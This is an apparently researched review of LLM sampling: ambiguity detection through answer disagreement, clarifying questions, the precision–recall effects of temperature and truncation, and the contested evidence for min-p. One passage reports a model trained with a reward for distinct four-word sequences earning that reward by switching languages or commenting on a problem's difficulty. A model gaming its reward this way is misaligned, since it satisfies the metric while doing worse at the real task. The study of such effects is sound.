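*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software can detect ambiguous questions by asking a model each question several times and measuring how much the answers disagree. The study used models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, drew ten answers per question at a temperature of 0.5 and top-p = 0.9, and scored disagreement in several ways, including semantic entropy. The method was almost useless on text questions, where a randomly chosen ambiguous question scored higher than a randomly chosen clear one 49–57% of the time and 50% is chance. It did somewhat better on questions about images, reaching 67% at best.

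Sampling settings can hide evidence of a second reading, as they did in Saparina and Lapata's test. When two readings compete at one token and temperature is applied before top-p, T = 0.5 and top-p = 0.9 remove the less likely reading if its original probability is below 25%. An ambiguity detector should therefore sample at a temperature of about 1 without top-k or top-p, although this won't help when the model is almost certain of one reading.

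Chen and colleagues' own method makes small mechanical changes to the question, such as replacing a word with a dictionary synonym or "Who's" with "Who is", and measures disagreement among the answers to all the versions combined. This raised the results to 50–65% on text questions and up to 79% on images. They avoided using a language model to rephrase the question because it would first have to interpret the question one way. In one test, using a model for this step lowered the result from 71% to 64%.

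Clear questions can also produce scattered answers. Asked "Where is the Colosseum?", a model may answer "Rome", "Italy" or "Europe", all of which are true. Lee and colleagues therefore call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under a single reading. By that definition, 206 questions that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous in one dataset were clear. Semantic entropy would count "Rome" and "Italy" as different meanings, because being in Italy doesn't imply being in Rome.

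A model's ignorance also makes ambiguity harder to detect. A model that doesn't know the answer to a clear question may invent several different ones, while a model that has never heard of the US state can't name its capital, so its answers may agree even though the question is ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes how software that treats disagreement as a sign of error will flag good answers to ambiguous questions, because uncertainty scores don't separate ambiguity from ignorance. Disagreement is a reason to recheck the question, but agreement is weak evidence that the question was clear.

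### Asking the user

A clarifying question can close Majumdar's resolvable gap by bringing in the missing context, but models seldom ask one. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, now old, on a sample of 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, they nearly always answered it, and even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer.

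The models recognised ambiguity less well than the 60–80% suggests, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. Chen and colleagues found the same weakness when they asked models directly. Their replies separated ambiguous from clear text questions only 50–55% of the time. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards direct answers, but they did not test this.

Software can use disagreement between sampled answers to decide when the model should ask for clarification. Richter and Papadakis simulated a system that samples ten programs from GPT-4.1-mini and has the model ask a question whenever the programs behave differently. A language model with access to the intended behaviour played the user. The share of ambiguous MBPP tasks solved rose from 36% to 51%, still far below the 76% for clear descriptions.

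The system failed when all ten programs made the same mistake, because there was no difference between them to prompt a question. This happened in 11–50% of cases, depending on the set of vague tasks. Asking questions could also make the programs more likely to agree on a wrong reading. If two programs are based on the same misreading of the task but handle an empty list differently, the model asks about empty lists. The user's reply removes that difference but not the misreading. On ambiguous MBPP tasks, agreement on a wrong reading rose from 23% before any questions to 37% after one and 49% by the end.

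Saparina and Lapata studied clarification in conversations about short passages and in requests for SQL. In one conversation, about Silesia, a region of Central Europe, the user asks "What other state ruled it?" although several states did. The table gives the share of ambiguous requests for which a method produced every valid answer. When the method was to ask a clarifying question, a simulated user gave every reply it could generate, and the model answered each one.

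| Method | Conversations | SQL requests |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11% | 0% |
| Ten independent samples | 19% | 0% |
| Clarifying question | 37% | 8% |
| List the readings in one response | 46% | 4% |
| List the readings, after training | 61% | 74% |
| Clarifying question, after the same training | 55% | 63% |

In both settings, asking a clarifying question produced the full set of answers for more requests than repeated sampling did, but the untrained model still missed at least one answer for most requests. Training the model to list the possible readings helped much more. The training rewarded the model for covering all the valid answers to ambiguous requests and for not inventing extra readings of clear ones. It also improved the clarifying questions, because a model has to identify the possible readings before it can ask a useful question.

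A model is more likely to cover different readings of a prompt by listing them in one response than by answering in several separate runs. Once it has written "if you mean the country, Tbilisi", those words make a different reading more likely to come next. Separate runs don't influence each other, so each one can give the same most likely reading.

These results are uncertain because the users were simulated. A real person may not know enough to answer an open question, such as which period of Silesian history they meant, or may just reply "no". Saparina and Lapata suggest offering the possible interpretations as options and letting users write their own reply if none fits. They did not test which form of question people prefer.

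## Why does a higher temperature add errors faster than useful variety?

For most positions in a text, only a few of the tens of thousands of possible tokens are acceptable. Raising the temperature moves probability from the most likely tokens to all the others, and the unacceptable ones are so numerous that together they soon receive most of it. Useful variety increases at first, then usually levels off and shrinks while errors keep rising.

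### Precision and recall

*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) separates errors from useful variety with two measures: precision, the share of a model's outputs that are acceptable, and recall, the share of acceptable outputs that the model can generate. A model that always answers "apple" when asked to name a fruit has perfect precision but very low recall. A model that can name every fruit but says "chair" half the time has perfect recall but 50% precision.

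Entropy can't distinguish errors from useful variety because it measures only spread. Drawing tokens uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary gives the highest possible entropy but produces gibberish. Counting distinct phrases has the same weakness. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained a model with a reward for producing many different four-word sequences. On competition maths, the model often earned the reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was, and it did worse than a model with no reward for diversity.

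The simplest formal definition of recall asks only whether the model gives an acceptable text any probability at all. That is useless for studying temperature, since the softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero and recall would always be 100%. Verine and colleagues therefore use a version that compares how much probability each text gets:

precision = Σ min(λ × P(x), Q(x))

recall = Σ min(P(x), Q(x) / λ)

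P(x) is the probability of text x in a reference distribution, such as human writing, and Q(x) is the model's probability for it. For precision, λ is large, so only acceptable texts count, and each counts in full. For recall, λ is small. A text counts in full if the model generates it at least λ times as often as it occurs in the reference distribution, and in part if less often.

Suppose ten of 50,000 tokens are acceptable at some position, and the reference gives each of them 10%. At T = 1, the model gives one of the ten 90% and the other nine 1% each, and spreads the last 1% evenly over the 49,990 unacceptable tokens. With λ = 0.5, the most likely token contributes its full reference probability of 0.1 to recall and each of the other nine contributes 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, so recall is 0.28. The last column of the table gives the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy.

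| T | Favourite token | Other nine acceptable tokens | Precision | Recall | Equivalent number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 99% | 28% | 2 |
| 1.3 | 60% | 17% | 77% | 44% | 45 |
| 1.5 | 30% | 14% | 44% | 37% | 1,490 |
| 2 | 4% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 32,800 |

At T = 2, 92% of tokens are mistakes and the nine neglected tokens are rarer than at T = 1, even though T = 2 scores best by far on entropy. Recall peaks near T = 1.3, where almost a quarter of the tokens are wrong.

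Top-k, top-p and min-p do the opposite of raising the temperature, removing mistakes along with some acceptable texts. *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) describes this as giving up recall for precision, and explains why it is usually worthwhile. Training favours recall because it heavily penalises a model for ruling out real text. But readers notice a bad sentence, and rarely notice that the model could not have written some other good one. In the paper's tests, truncation worsened the model's scores on measures that emphasise recall, while some settings improved its scores on measures that emphasise precision. The precision measures also tracked an automatic score of text quality most closely.

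Precision and recall are ways to analyse samplers such as top-p, and a sampler can favour one or the other without being designed around them. "Precision-recall sampling" does not appear to be the name of any decoding method.

Even plain sampling at T = 1 produces less varied text than humans write. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compared models' continuations of a text with the continuations in their training data. For OLMo, an open model, the gap in variety was 41 with plain sampling, 51 with top-p and 120 with greedy decoding, where 0 would mean that the model's text was as varied as the training text. Truncation therefore widens an existing gap, and raising the temperature can seem like a way to close it.

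### Few good tokens, many bad ones

Verine and colleagues prove a limit on what heat can do. Let V be the size of the vocabulary and Z the largest gap between any two logits. At temperature T, no token can have a probability above e^(Z/T) / V. Multiplying this over a text of L tokens and adding up all the acceptable texts gives

precision ≤ (number of acceptable texts / V^L) × e^(Z × L / T)

The limit on recall is the same expression divided by λ. As T grows, the exponential shrinks towards 1, and the limit on precision falls towards the share of acceptable texts among all possible strings of tokens, which is tiny. In the example with ten acceptable tokens, Z is 15.3, so precision for a single token is at most 0.4% at T = 5. At T = 2 the limit is 42%, far above the actual 8%, and at T = 1 it is above 100%, so it doesn't constrain precision. The limit therefore shows that precision is very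 low at extreme temperatures, but it is too loose to show what happens in the ordinary range.

For the ordinary range, Verine and colleagues worked through an artificial model that matches the reference everywhere except at two positions. At one position, it gives some acceptable tokens too little probability, and heat helps by evening them out. At the other, it gives a small probability ε to the unacceptable tokens, and heat does damage. If n unacceptable tokens share ε equally, their combined weight before rescaling is

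n^(1 − 1/T) × ε^(1/T)

With ε = 1% and n = 49,990, the combined weight of the bad tokens is 0.01 at T = 1, 0.35 at T = 1.3 and 22.4 at T = 2. Over the same range, the combined weight of the ten acceptable tokens in the example grows from 0.99 to 1.85. Each bad token remains unlikely on its own, but there are many of them, and their number, n, has a larger effect on their combined weight as T rises.

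In this artificial model, precision falls whenever the temperature rises. Recall often rises to a peak, then declines and settles below its value at T = 1. Verine and colleagues prove that this decline must happen if the vocabulary is much larger than the set of acceptable tokens, or if the model was already close to the reference. The second condition means that a good model has little to gain from a higher temperature, since it is missing little variety.

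Verine and colleagues tested the assumption that few tokens are acceptable. They used a strong language model as a stand-in for the reference and counted how many tokens it needed to cover 90% of the probability at the most open position in each text. The model needed 0.03% of the vocabulary for programming problems and 3.9% for stories. Covering 99% took 8% and 25%, respectively. The assumption therefore fits code much better than fiction, although the researchers regard these figures as upper estimates because the stand-in model also has a noisy tail.

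### Heat on sums, programs and stories

Verine and colleagues' cleanest test used a tiny model that wrote arithmetic examples, each made up of two two-digit numbers and the remainder when their product is divided by 97. The training data had too few numbers beginning with certain digits, to imitate a model that has learned some good options poorly. As the temperature rose, recall (the share of possible examples that the model produced correctly) at first increased, then declined and eventually fell to zero.

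They then tested Llama 3.1 chat models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, along with versions trained further on feedback from running their code, on 165 hard programming problems at temperatures from 0.2 to 2. They measured precision as the chance that a single attempt works (pass@1), and recall as the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works (pass@100) minus pass@1. Lowering the temperature raised precision and reduced recall, except that the smaller model with extra training had the same precision at every temperature. Raising the temperature improved recall little or not at all, then reduced it.

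Stories are harder to score because nobody can list all the acceptable ones. Researchers instead turn each text into an embedding and look at its neighbours. *SOL* (2026) defines precision as the fraction of generated texts that fall in the neighbourhood of a real text, and recall as the fraction of real texts that fall in the neighbourhood of a generated one. The results depend on neighbourhood size. In one *SOL* comparison of two samplers, a related measure called coverage improved by 1.9 percentage points, but by only 0.25 with a larger neighbourhood. Small differences in recall for stories therefore don't mean much.

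By this kind of measure, raising the temperature again gave stories little or no extra recall before recall fell. Top-p did not improve recall either. Without truncation, a story model had a precision of 85% and a recall of 9%. With p = 0.8 these became 89% and 3%, and with p = 0.5 they became 99.6% and 0.1%. At p = 0.9, however, both were lower than without truncation (81% and 6%), which a simple trade-off between precision and recall does not explain.

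A higher temperature sometimes helps, particularly when a computer can check the answers and discard the failures. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on a standard set of programming problems at twelve temperatures. They measured pass@100, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 100 programs works, so errors only waste computing time. Pass@100 rose from 85% at T = 0.8 to 91% at T = 2.6, then dropped steeply near T = 3. The working programs also became more varied in structure, scoring 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.072 at T = 0.8. The peak is at a much higher temperature than in the artificial example, so the temperature at which gains stop has to be found by experiment for each model and task.

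### Training for recall instead

Verine and colleagues conclude that a model should learn broad coverage in training, after which lowering the temperature can restore precision. They keep the usual logarithmic penalty but change how much each token or text counts:

- Trunc-R trains only on the texts that the model currently finds least likely.
- c-Div multiplies each token's penalty by Q^(1 − α), where Q is the model's current probability for the token. With α = 1.4, a token at 1% counts 6.3 times as much as it normally would, and one at 90% counts about as much as before.
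- λ-PR ignores tokens that already have enough probability and weights the others so as to improve one chosen point on the trade-off between precision and recall.

Some older losses do the reverse. GOLD, for example, is the same as c-Div with α = 0.5, so a token with a probability of 1% counts only a tenth as much. A story model trained with GOLD had 99% precision and 0.2% recall.

The table lists precision, then recall, as percentages. Olmo-1B is a small open model, and the code task consists of simple Python problems. The 8-billion-parameter model ran at a temperature of 0.5 and the others at 1.

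| Training | Stories, Olmo-1B | Code, Olmo-1B | Code, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 / 9 | 42 / 37 | 9 / 39 |
| Trunc-R | 86 / 9 | 30 / 43 | not tested |
| c-Div | 54 / 12 | 30 / 46 | 8 / 43 |
| λ-PR | 81 / 13 | 6 / 48 | 8 / 42 |

For stories, λ-PR raised recall on Olmo-1B without lowering precision. On the Llama model, it raised recall from 4% to 27% but lowered precision from 83% to 57%.

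Recall on the code tasks is harder to interpret because it is pass@100 minus pass@1, so it can rise just because the first attempt got worse. Adding pass@1 to recall gives pass@100, which for Olmo-1B was 79% with ordinary training, 76% with c-Div and 55% with λ-PR. The training that "improved recall" therefore left the model solving fewer problems in 100 tries. For the Llama model, pass@100 rose from 48% to 52% with c-Div.

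Raising the temperature looks worse by the same arithmetic. Ordinary Olmo-1B reached its highest recall on code at T = 1.6, with 20% precision and 47% recall. Its recall had risen by ten points, but its pass@100 had fallen from 79% to 67%. Verine and colleagues give two results for c-Div at T = 1, one with 21% precision and 50% recall and the other with 30% precision and 46% recall. Either is a better trade-off than raising the ordinary model's temperature, though they note that the new losses can be less stable in training.

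Fithian and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting pass@100 directly. They had Qwen3-4B write five solutions to each problem, each time showing it the earlier ones and asking for something different. Without checking whether the solutions were correct, they removed the earlier ones from the prompts and trained the model on all five as if it had written each from scratch. On the same programming problems, pass@100 rose from 85% to 96%, while pass@1 fell from 76% to 74%. Training on five independent solutions raised pass@100 by less than a point, so the gain came from asking for different solutions. At its best temperature, the original model's pass@100 was five points below the trained model's, although the margins of error overlap.

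Training doesn't fully remove the trade-off between accuracy and variety. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) compared training methods by pass@1 and pass@256, and no model was best at every number of attempts.

### Good tokens that rank below bad ones

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models and argue that two separate faults prevent a cutoff from solving this problem. Models don't reliably rank valid tokens above invalid ones, which they call a failure of order calibration. Models also put too much probability on a few of the valid tokens, a failure of shape calibration. A good enough cutoff would work if the only problem were that unacceptable tokens had uniformly low probabilities, below those of acceptable ones, as Verine and colleagues assume.

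A model can rank good tokens below bad ones. For example, Qwen3.5-35B was asked for a very short story and had begun with "In". The most likely next token was "2045", which led to a story about the last library. The token ranked 507th completed the word "Inebriated" and led to a good story about a streetlamp, but the 508th was a Chinese word that spoiled the sentence. "Darth", which led to a good story set in Darth Vader's castle, ranked about 35,000th. No cutoff could keep "Darth" without also keeping thousands of bad tokens.

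Banayeeanzade and colleagues measure this with precision and recall at a single step. They call a token valid if at least one valid answer can follow it. For any cutoff,

local precision = valid tokens kept / all tokens kept

local recall = valid answers still reachable / all valid answers that could follow the text so far

Suppose a cutoff keeps four tokens, three of them valid, and those three lead to 60 of the 100 valid answers. Local precision is then 75% and local recall is 60%. Local precision counts every kept token equally, so an invalid token with a one-in-a-million chance lowers it as much as one with a 20% chance.

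The researchers labeled the tokens by forcing the model to use each candidate in turn, completing the text by greedy decoding and having another language model grade the result. They tested every tenth candidate among the top thousand at each step, for up to three tokens in a row. They then looked for the best precision and recall that any cutoff could achieve, even one that changed from step to step. The best trade-off was poor at the first token and got worse at the second and third. Larger models did slightly better overall, but when the cutoff had to keep precision at 80%, recall stayed low and did not rise consistently with model size.

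### How small losses multiply

A text is valid only if every token keeps it valid, and the model can generate it only if every token passes the cutoff. Precision and recall for a whole text are therefore the products of their values at each step. Banayeeanzade and colleagues use this to show that a modest loss at each step becomes a huge one over a long text.

Call a step hard if every cutoff that keeps precision high there must lose a fixed share of the valid answers. Suppose a text has 20 hard steps, and that at each one, a precision of 99% or more costs at least 20% of the valid answers. The user wants at least 90% of texts to be valid. At most ten steps can then have a precision below 99%, because 0.99^11 is already less than 0.9. Each of the other ten loses a fifth of the answers, so at most 0.8^10, or 11%, remain reachable. With 40 hard steps, the figure is 0.8^30, or about 0.1%. In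 general, for m hard steps and a required validity of 1 − δ,

recall ≤ exp(−ρ × (m − ln(1/(1 − δ)) / η))

as long as the part in the outer brackets is positive. Here η is the loss of precision that still counts as small, and ρ is the loss of recall that comes with it, both as negative logarithms. In the example, η = −ln 0.99 and ρ = −ln 0.8.

The theorem depends on how many steps are hard, and an experiment that goes three tokens deep can't show how many there are in a page of text. It also assumes that the sampler picks evenly among the tokens it keeps. Real samplers use the model's probabilities, so they can keep many bad tokens and still rarely pick one. A loose cutoff therefore does less harm in practice than in the theorem, but a bad pick in the wrong place can still do harm. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, traced the loss of accuracy at high temperatures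 to wrong tokens at a few sensitive positions.

A second theorem shows that raising the temperature would still add errors even if every valid token ranked above every invalid one. It assumes that each token's probability is a fixed fraction q of the probability of the token ranked just above it. If v tokens are valid, the chance of drawing an invalid one is q^v. A higher temperature raises q, which makes the probabilities of the valid tokens more even but also increases the chance of drawing an invalid one.

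Suppose two tokens are valid at each step and no more than 1% of texts may be invalid. Then q² can be at most 0.01 and q at most 0.1, so the best valid token has to be at least ten times as likely as the other one. Banayeeanzade and colleagues measure diversity as the exponential of the entropy among the valid answers, divided by the number of valid answers. It is 1 if the model picks evenly among them. With odds of ten to one, two valid tokens count as 1.36 equal choices, so diversity is 0.68 at a single step and 0.68^10, or about 2%, over ten steps. The general limit is

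diversity ≤ e^(−m × c(ε))

where m is the number of steps with at least two valid tokens, ε is the permitted share of invalid texts, and c(ε) approaches ln 2 as ε approaches zero. At near-perfect validity, ten such steps cap diversity at 1/2^10, or 1/1024. Ten two-way choices allow 1,024 valid texts, and a sampler that must almost never make a mistake has to take the top token almost every time, so it writes one of them over and over.

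The cap is much looser when some errors are tolerable. If 20% of texts may be invalid, the cap is 47%, but that is generous because it allows each of the ten steps to account for the full 20%. If the steps share the errors evenly, the same calculation gives about 5%.

The assumption about q matters a great deal, because a model that gave two valid tokens 49.9% each and almost nothing to the rest would have both high validity and full diversity. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that real distributions fall off steeply at the top, roughly as the theorem assumes, and then have a long, slowly declining tail. They present the formula as a convenient approximation, not a description of any model.

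### Random digits and US states

Tests with a known set of valid answers don't need a grader. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked models for a sequence of random digits. There are 100 valid answers of length two and 10,000 of length four, and a good random generator would make all of them equally likely. They calculated the exact probability of every valid sequence at each temperature for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. A few sequences were many times more likely than the rest. Raising the temperature made the rare sequences more common, but it increased the share of invalid answers even faster. The trade-off got worse with each added digit, as the theorem predicts, and was worse still when the prompt also limited the sum of the digits.

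Asking for a random US state gave the same pattern. The model favoured a few states, and raising the temperature moved a large share of the probability to invalid answers before it evened out the probabilities of the fifty states. Commercial models also favour certain answers. When asked at its default settings to name a random city in the world, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile".

These tests can also separate the two faults. The researchers built a cutoff that uses the number of valid tokens at each step, but not their identities, and keeps that many from the top of the list. With Llama 3.1 8B, it achieved perfect validity and perfect diversity on the state question. All the valid tokens must therefore have ranked above the invalid ones, and raising the temperature was enough to even out the probabilities of those that remained. Top-k, top-p and min-p fell short because none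 of them could find the point where the valid tokens end. On digits with no other condition, the same cutoff often came close to perfect across four families of models, although not for Llama 3.1 8B. When the digits' sum was limited, it remained well short because the ranking was wrong. A model can give a digit that makes the total too large as much probability as one that doesn't.

### What a perfect filter would add

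For stories, jokes, poems and similar requests, the researchers tried a filter that used the grader's labels to allow only valid tokens. They applied it to the first two tokens, then let the model continue normally. They compared it with ordinary methods over a range of temperatures and cutoffs, and took the most diverse setting at which at least 80% of the output was valid. Diversity is the average embedding distance between answers. Self-BLEU measures how much the answers share phrases, so a lower score means more variety. The ± figures are the reported spreads.

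| Method | Embedding diversity | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that knows the valid tokens | 0.40 ± 0.15 | 0.69 ± 0.21 |
| Top-k | 0.33 ± 0.14 | 0.71 ± 0.17 |
| Min-p | 0.29 ± 0.13 | 0.80 ± 0.16 |
| Top-p | 0.25 ± 0.12 | 0.86 ± 0.13 |
| Temperature only | 0.25 ± 0.11 | 0.86 ± 0.12 |

Even two filtered tokens gave the highest average, which suggests that some good openings are ones that models almost never produce. But the lead over top-k is 0.07, about half the spread, and the lead over top-p is only equal to the spread. The ranking of the ordinary methods is even less certain. The researchers tried six values of k but only four of m for min-p (0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9), which leaves out much of the range that min-p users favour.

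The grader also makes these results less certain. It was a version of Qwen3.5-35B, which also wrote some of the stories, and it counted a token as valid only if the finished text scored at least 9 out of 10 for grammar, meaning and overall quality. It agreed with human labels on 81 of 100 texts, and GPT-5.4 agreed with the grader only 73% of the time. Random grading errors would make valid and invalid tokens look mixed up even if a model had ranked them perfectly, so this test probably overstates the ordering problem. Completing the text by sampling instead of greedy decoding made almost no difference to the results.

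The definition of diversity also treats all valid answers as equally desirable. That makes sense for random digits, but someone who asks for stories may not want them to begin in Darth Vader's castle as often as in 2045.

### Variety without extra heat

A set of answers can become more varied even if each answer's probabilities stay the same. In the shop example, four darts thrown separately at the line of probabilities might all land on "closed", which covers the first half. Darts at evenly spaced points, such as 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, would give "closed" twice, "shut" once and "empty" once. If a single random shift moves all four together, each dart still has the usual odds of landing on each word. The spacing works best if tokens with similar meanings sit next to each other on the line. *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off* (2026) describes a method, DAST,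 that rearranges the vocabulary in this way to make the answers more varied without changing the distribution of any one of them or slowing generation. DAST can't correct the distribution itself, so an answer with a one-in-a-million chance would remain just as rare.

Changing the prompt can bring out correct answers that a model rarely gives. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) tested six open-weight models on logic puzzles with two, four or six correct solutions, asking each question 32 times. Every model favoured one solution. Raising the temperature by 0.25 increased the spread over the correct solutions by only 2 to 7 percentage points in the three models studied most closely, and after a larger rise two of those three gave almost no valid answers. Shuffling the order of the facts and relabelling the options at random for each request increased the spread by 28 to 43 points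 in all six models, with little or no loss of validity.

The models could find the solutions they had neglected. When Hou and Tang added facts that left only one solution possible, the three main models found it 95–100% of the time on average, however rarely they had chosen it before. The models usually favoured the solution that an orderly search through the options would reach first, so changing the order changed the favourite. How to broaden the answers depends on where the order comes from. When the task was to schedule a meeting, most models chose the earliest free time, and shuffling the text of the prompt did not broaden their answers.

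## Does min-p give more variety at the same quality?

Min-p keeps text coherent at high temperatures, such as 3, where top-p produces gibberish, but it shows no clear advantage when each method uses settings that suit it. A user who wants varied text can use min-p at a high temperature or top-p at a lower one, and the better method is the one that gives more variety at the same quality.

### Accuracy at high temperatures

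Nguyen and colleagues argue that min-p helps with story writing, where hundreds of names could suit a new character but only one is correct when that character returns. They argue that a user can raise the temperature to 2 or 3 with min-p and get varied names without later mix-ups. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, gave the paper one of its rare oral presentations in 2025.

They tested accuracy on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and grade-school maths problems (GSM8K). Each cell below gives accuracy with top-p, then with min-p. At T = 0 the two are identical.

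| T | GPQA, Mistral 7B | GSM8K, Mistral 7B | GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 39% | 85% |
| 0.7 | 29% / 29% | 36% / 35% | 83% / 83% |
| 1 | 25% / 26% | 28% / 31% | 80% / 80% |
| 1.5 | 25% / 28% | 1% / 18% | 48% / 67% |
| 2 | 6% / 26% | 0% / 6% | 0% / 32% |
| 3 | 0% / 25% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

On the maths problems, both methods lose accuracy as the temperature rises, but min-p does so at higher temperatures. The GPQA column is weak evidence for min-p because each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%, and Mistral 7B never scores much higher. Min-p's result at T = 3 shows that the model still produced readable answers, but it doesn't show that the model could still reason. Mistral Large, which has 123 billion parameters, scored higher at low temperature, but with min-p its GPQA score fell from 38% at T = 0.5 to 27% at T = 2.

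A higher cutoff protects accuracy, but mostly by cancelling the effect of the temperature. With m = 0.7, Mistral 7B solved 40% of the maths problems at T = 3, about as many as with greedy decoding. But this setting removes every token that was less than 34% (0.7^3) as likely as the most likely token at T = 1, which leaves little variety.

Nguyen and colleagues measured variety and accuracy together in one experiment. They sampled several solutions to each maths problem from Mistral 7B, scored the majority answer for accuracy, and measured variety by how widely the embeddings of the correct solutions spread. Across many temperatures and cutoffs, the best min-p settings were both more accurate and more varied than the best top-p settings. This is the most direct support for min-p, but it comes from one small model on one task.

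### Extra tries and lucky scores

Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare about 700 creative writing outputs per setting with outputs sampled at T = 1 without truncation. Min-p with m = 0.1 at T = 1.5 won 56.5% of its comparisons and top-p = 0.9 at T = 1 won 50.1%, each with a margin of error of about 3.7 points. The lead looks smaller in the full results, where the same min-p setting with a different random seed won only 52.9% and top-p = 0.98 at T = 0.8 won 51.3%.

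Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined all of the paper's evidence. They found that in this writing test min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as basic sampling. Trying more settings raises the best score even if none of them is really better. A margin of error of 3.7 points corresponds to a standard error of about 1.9, so the best of ten equally good settings would score about 2.9 points too high by luck. The best of five would score 2.2 points too high, and a single setting would on average gain nothing.

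To remove this advantage, Schaeffer and colleagues tested nine small open models on GSM8K, each with and without post-training, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. They tried six cutoffs each for top-k, top-p and min-p, and ran every combination with three random seeds. This took about 6,000 GPU-hours. To estimate how well a user would do with a given amount of tuning, they drew N settings at random for each sampler, kept the best score, and averaged it over 150 repeats, for every N from 1 to 100.

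With equal tuning, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other samplers. In a blog post also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better on the other three. Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that the test had used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. A rerun with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p did best on two post-trained Gemma 2 models.

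This result undermines the claim that min-p reaches higher accuracy, but it provides little evidence about variety, which the test did not measure. Many of the models scored best at low temperatures, where every truncation rule keeps nearly the same few tokens, so a tie in the best scores is expected.

### Fifty-four readers and three stories

Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to rate stories that Llama 3 70B wrote in response to "Write me a creative story?" They kept the ratings of the 54 readers who passed attention checks. For each setting, readers saw three samples and rated their quality and diversity, meaning how much the three differed, from 1 to 10. The table shows the settings that allowed more variety, top-p = 0.9 and min-p with m = 0.05.

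| T | Quality: basic | Quality: top-p | Quality: min-p | Diversity: basic | Diversity: top-p | Diversity: min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.96 | 7.67 | 8.02 | 7.66 | 7.04 | 7.74 |
| 2 | 7.85 | 7.75 | 7.98 | 7.57 | 7.66 | 7.96 |
| 3 | 6.83 | 7.11 | 7.57 | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.66 |

The version of the paper that ICLR reviewed left out the scores for basic sampling, a third of the data. Nguyen and colleagues added them to the final version after Schaeffer and colleagues found them in the public files. The reviewed paper claimed that min-p beat top-p "across all settings", based on one statistical test that pooled every score. Those scores included a second group of settings, with top-p at 0.1. That value leaves only one candidate whenever the most likely token has a probability of at least 10%, so the three stories were nearly the same, and top-p scored only about 2 for diversity.

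Schaeffer and colleagues instead tested each of the 12 comparisons in the table separately, to see whether min-p scored higher than each rival on each measure at each temperature. Min-p scored significantly higher in five at the usual 5% threshold. But if 12 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 46% chance of at least one, so they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Only one comparison then passed, min-p's higher quality than basic sampling at T = 3. With a stricter starting threshold of 1%, none did.

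Those results don't show that the samplers are equal. Min-p has the highest average in every row, for both quality and diversity, and a strict correction can hide small real differences. The study's design is a bigger problem than the choice of test. All the readers saw the same stories, so their scores can't separate the effect of the sampler from the luck of which three samples were drawn. Basic sampling at T = 1 appeared unchanged in both groups of settings, which gives an idea of how large that luck is. Its quality score was 7.55 in one group and 7.96 in the other, and its diversity score was 7.08 and 7.66. Nine of min-p's 12 leads in the table are smaller than these gaps.

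Nguyen and colleagues also reported that readers often described min-p's stories as more coherent and creative. When Schaeffer and colleagues classified the readers' written comments, they found that more readers preferred basic sampling than min-p, and only slightly more preferred min-p than top-p.

### The second study of readers

Nguyen and colleagues replied with a new study, added to the paper's appendix. They had found that the Hugging Face Transformers library, which generated the original stories, applied temperature after truncation, although the paper's main text describes the opposite order. When temperature is applied last, even a story at T = 3 uses only words that were plausible at T = 1, which narrows the differences between samplers. They also suspected that readers had skimmed the stories. One passage written with basic sampling at T = 3 included "water cascader down massive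 cavern" and still received a 7 or 8.

The new study used vLLM, which applies temperature first. Readers judged one complete story per setting instead of three short samples, and they had more time, more pay and instructions to penalise incoherence. The table gives the quality scores, with two for basic sampling because it again appeared in both groups of settings.

| T | Basic | Top-p = 0.9 | Top-p = 0.95 | Min-p, m = 0.1 | Min-p, m = 0.05 |
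|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4, 7.2 | 6.7 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 1.0, 1.3 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 1.3 |

Min-p holds up far better at high temperatures, though its quality eventually collapses too. The point of collapse depends on m^T, which is how likely a token must be at T = 1, relative to the most likely token, to pass the cutoff. Quality stays above 7 when m^T is at least 1/100. It drops to about 6 at 1/400 (m = 0.05, T = 2) and 1/1000 (m = 0.1, T = 3), and to 1.3 at 1/8000 (m = 0.05, T = 3).

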